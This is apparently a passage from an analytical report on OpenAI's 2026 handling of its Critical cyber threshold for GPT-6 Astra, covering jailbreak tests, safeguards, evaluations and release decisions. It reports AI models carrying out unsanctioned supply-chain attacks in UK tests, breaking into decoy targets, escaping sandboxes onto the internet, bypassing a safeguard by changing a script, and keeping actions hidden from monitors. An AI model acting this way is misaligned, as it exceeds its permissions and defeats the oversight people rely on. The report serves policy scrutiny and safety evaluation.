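The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real products with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer simulated operations, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets.

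Both definitions of Critical mention hardened systems. OpenAI counted its browser and operating system as hardened, but a reader who preferred Irregular's stricter category could argue that Astra was still only High. That reader would certainly have rated the July model below Critical too, while a reader with a looser standard might have rated both models Critical. OpenAI made the cautious choice and rated Astra Critical, even though this meant more work and a later release.

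### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough, both against people who would misuse Astra and against Astra acting without permission.

On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity *jailbreak* tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. The share of prompts that got through therefore fell by almost four fifths, from 41 to 8.5 per cent.

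The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier GPT models. OpenAI explains in the system card that other AI models wrote the test's fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat those earlier models, so their low scores are unsurprising. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This is a fair check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't show how well Astra will resist the prompts that criminals will now write to defeat it.

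Attackers can also try more than once. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who tried ten different prompts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance should be much lower against the released model, because OpenAI's jailbreak tests left out the filters that surround it, and the company can restrict suspicious accounts. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. The 91.5 per cent figure measures only one layer of protection, which wouldn't be enough by itself.

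To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. It added decoy targets, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran the tests in a simulation, with no safeguards to stop the models, so the 56 per cent figure does not measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol does this in ordinary use.

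A score of zero is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on the number of tests. No attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

### A British test with the opposite result

On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. A *supply-chain attack* tampers with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates, which look very different from OpenAI's:

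| | OpenAI's decoy test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What counted | Attempts to reach decoy targets | Completed attacks that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the task |
| Protection against hacking | Switched off or only observing | OpenAI's filters switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. OpenAI designed its test around an accident it had just spent weeks trying to keep from recurring, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning to stay within its task in general. AISI also tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI may have changed the model before releasing it.

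Another difference is that OpenAI counted attempts and AISI counted completed attacks. A model that is better at hacking will complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them. AISI would have found similar results if both models had tried in 30 per cent of its runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeding in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all of them. So Astra isn't necessarily more willing to attack, but this is only slightly reassuring, since it must have tried in at least 29.2 per cent of the runs.

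Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that AISI still saw such actions in a minority of cases even when the instructions explicitly stated the task's limits.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary programming work, reviewers flagged 34 fairly serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, to about one task in 1,600. But in one of the 34 cases, Astra changed a script in a way that bypassed a safeguard, and it searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than its predecessor did.

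The filters and monitors switched off in these tests are the main protection for most customers, so AISI's result is more relevant to OpenAI's own training and testing, where models may run without those filters. The result also bears directly on OpenAI's 2023 request for evidence that a Critical model won't start such tasks by itself. A rate of 29.2 per cent in a simulation doesn't provide that evidence, even if a single simulated attack falls well short of the severe harm the framework covers.

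### After the release

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws and configuration errors that let them out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

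The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had also found a weakness in the monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

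OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was allowed to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November OpenAI cited this decision as an example of holding back a model that needed more safety work.

Other Critical models did go on sale. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Terra to all its main groups of paying users on 27 October, less than eight weeks after Astra. Terra costs a tenth as much as Astra per unit of text and has the protections OpenAI built for Astra. OpenAI's example of a suitable job is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. In 2025 this level of ability was supposed to stop development,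 but OpenAI came to consider it compatible with routine office work.

### The five conditions

The threshold was relevant, since hacking was clearly the right ability to track and few people would now call the danger imaginary. But the threshold describes what a model can do, while much of the trouble in 2026 came from what models did without being asked. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in and again after the September escape, both times without relying on a threshold. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release because of the model's behaviour.

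OpenAI *recognised* the threshold and acted on "cannot rule out" 25 days before it was sure the model had reached it, which is how the precautionary rule is meant to work. The dispute over the July model shows how much still depends on who interprets words like "hardened", which OpenAI did in both cases.

*Sufficient.* This is the most doubtful condition. The framework asks OpenAI's staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* reports results without giving the thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent would have delayed the release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned in 2025 that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because it generally gave no level of assurance for its safeguards. The September escape suggested that the protections for training were weaker than OpenAI had thought, although nothing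 that happened came near its definition of severe harm.

*Timely.* Customers got Astra after the safeguards were ready, but Astra already had its abilities when OpenAI began moving internal work on it to safer systems. Even the improved monitoring allowed for some delay. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they were expected to stop the work. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. By the time of the release, OpenAI also required models like Astra to pass alignment tests before employees could use them.

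*Binding.* OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays", and *Path to Astra* defends the release by citing OpenAI's own safeguards instead of invoking the marginal-risk clause. But nobody outside the company could have forced it to do any of this. Regulators probably couldn't have enforced the promise to halt, because OpenAI meets its duties in California and Europe through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

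### Whether the standard worked or gave way

In OpenAI's favour, it acted on a document it had written when its models were much weaker. It made an embarrassing announcement within a day, paused work that didn't meet new controls, monitored far more of what its models did, and restricted who could use Astra for hacking. Many people had expected a company in a race to find a reason the threshold didn't apply. OpenAI had also warned employees in the document that Critical models needed protection during development, which may have made the delay easier to defend inside the company.

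The less favourable account is that OpenAI stopped only part of the work, which falls short of a "halt". It had almost 16 months after publishing version 2 to specify what a Critical model would need, but did so only in the few weeks when it already had such a model and wanted to release it. It then judged for itself that the result was good enough.

Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on the dates. On 7 August it had determined only that Astra *might* be Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards during the development of a model that is forecast to reach that level, but it doesn't clearly require a halt. When OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September, it said the safeguards were sufficient. So the duty to halt arguably never took effect, because OpenAI finished the safeguards before it finished the assessment. This reading is defensible, but it would let a company avoid any halt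 by delaying its assessment until its safeguards were ready.

OpenAI might also have done much the same without a framework. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and described the release as deliberately conservative, even though it had already dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm also has plenty of reasons to be careful. The threshold seems to have worked well as a warning. There is much less evidence that it limited what OpenAI could do, because the company was still deciding what the threshold required after the model had reached it.

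A new version of the framework could settle some of this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version when Terra came out. OpenAI's November account of its safety process doesn't mention a new version, and the company had apparently not published one by early December.

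The old text therefore still applies to the other two categories, biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now has some experience of protecting a model that can hack almost anything, but if a model could help an expert design a new pathogen, or do AI research entirely by itself, the company's published standard is still to halt until it has worked out what to do.
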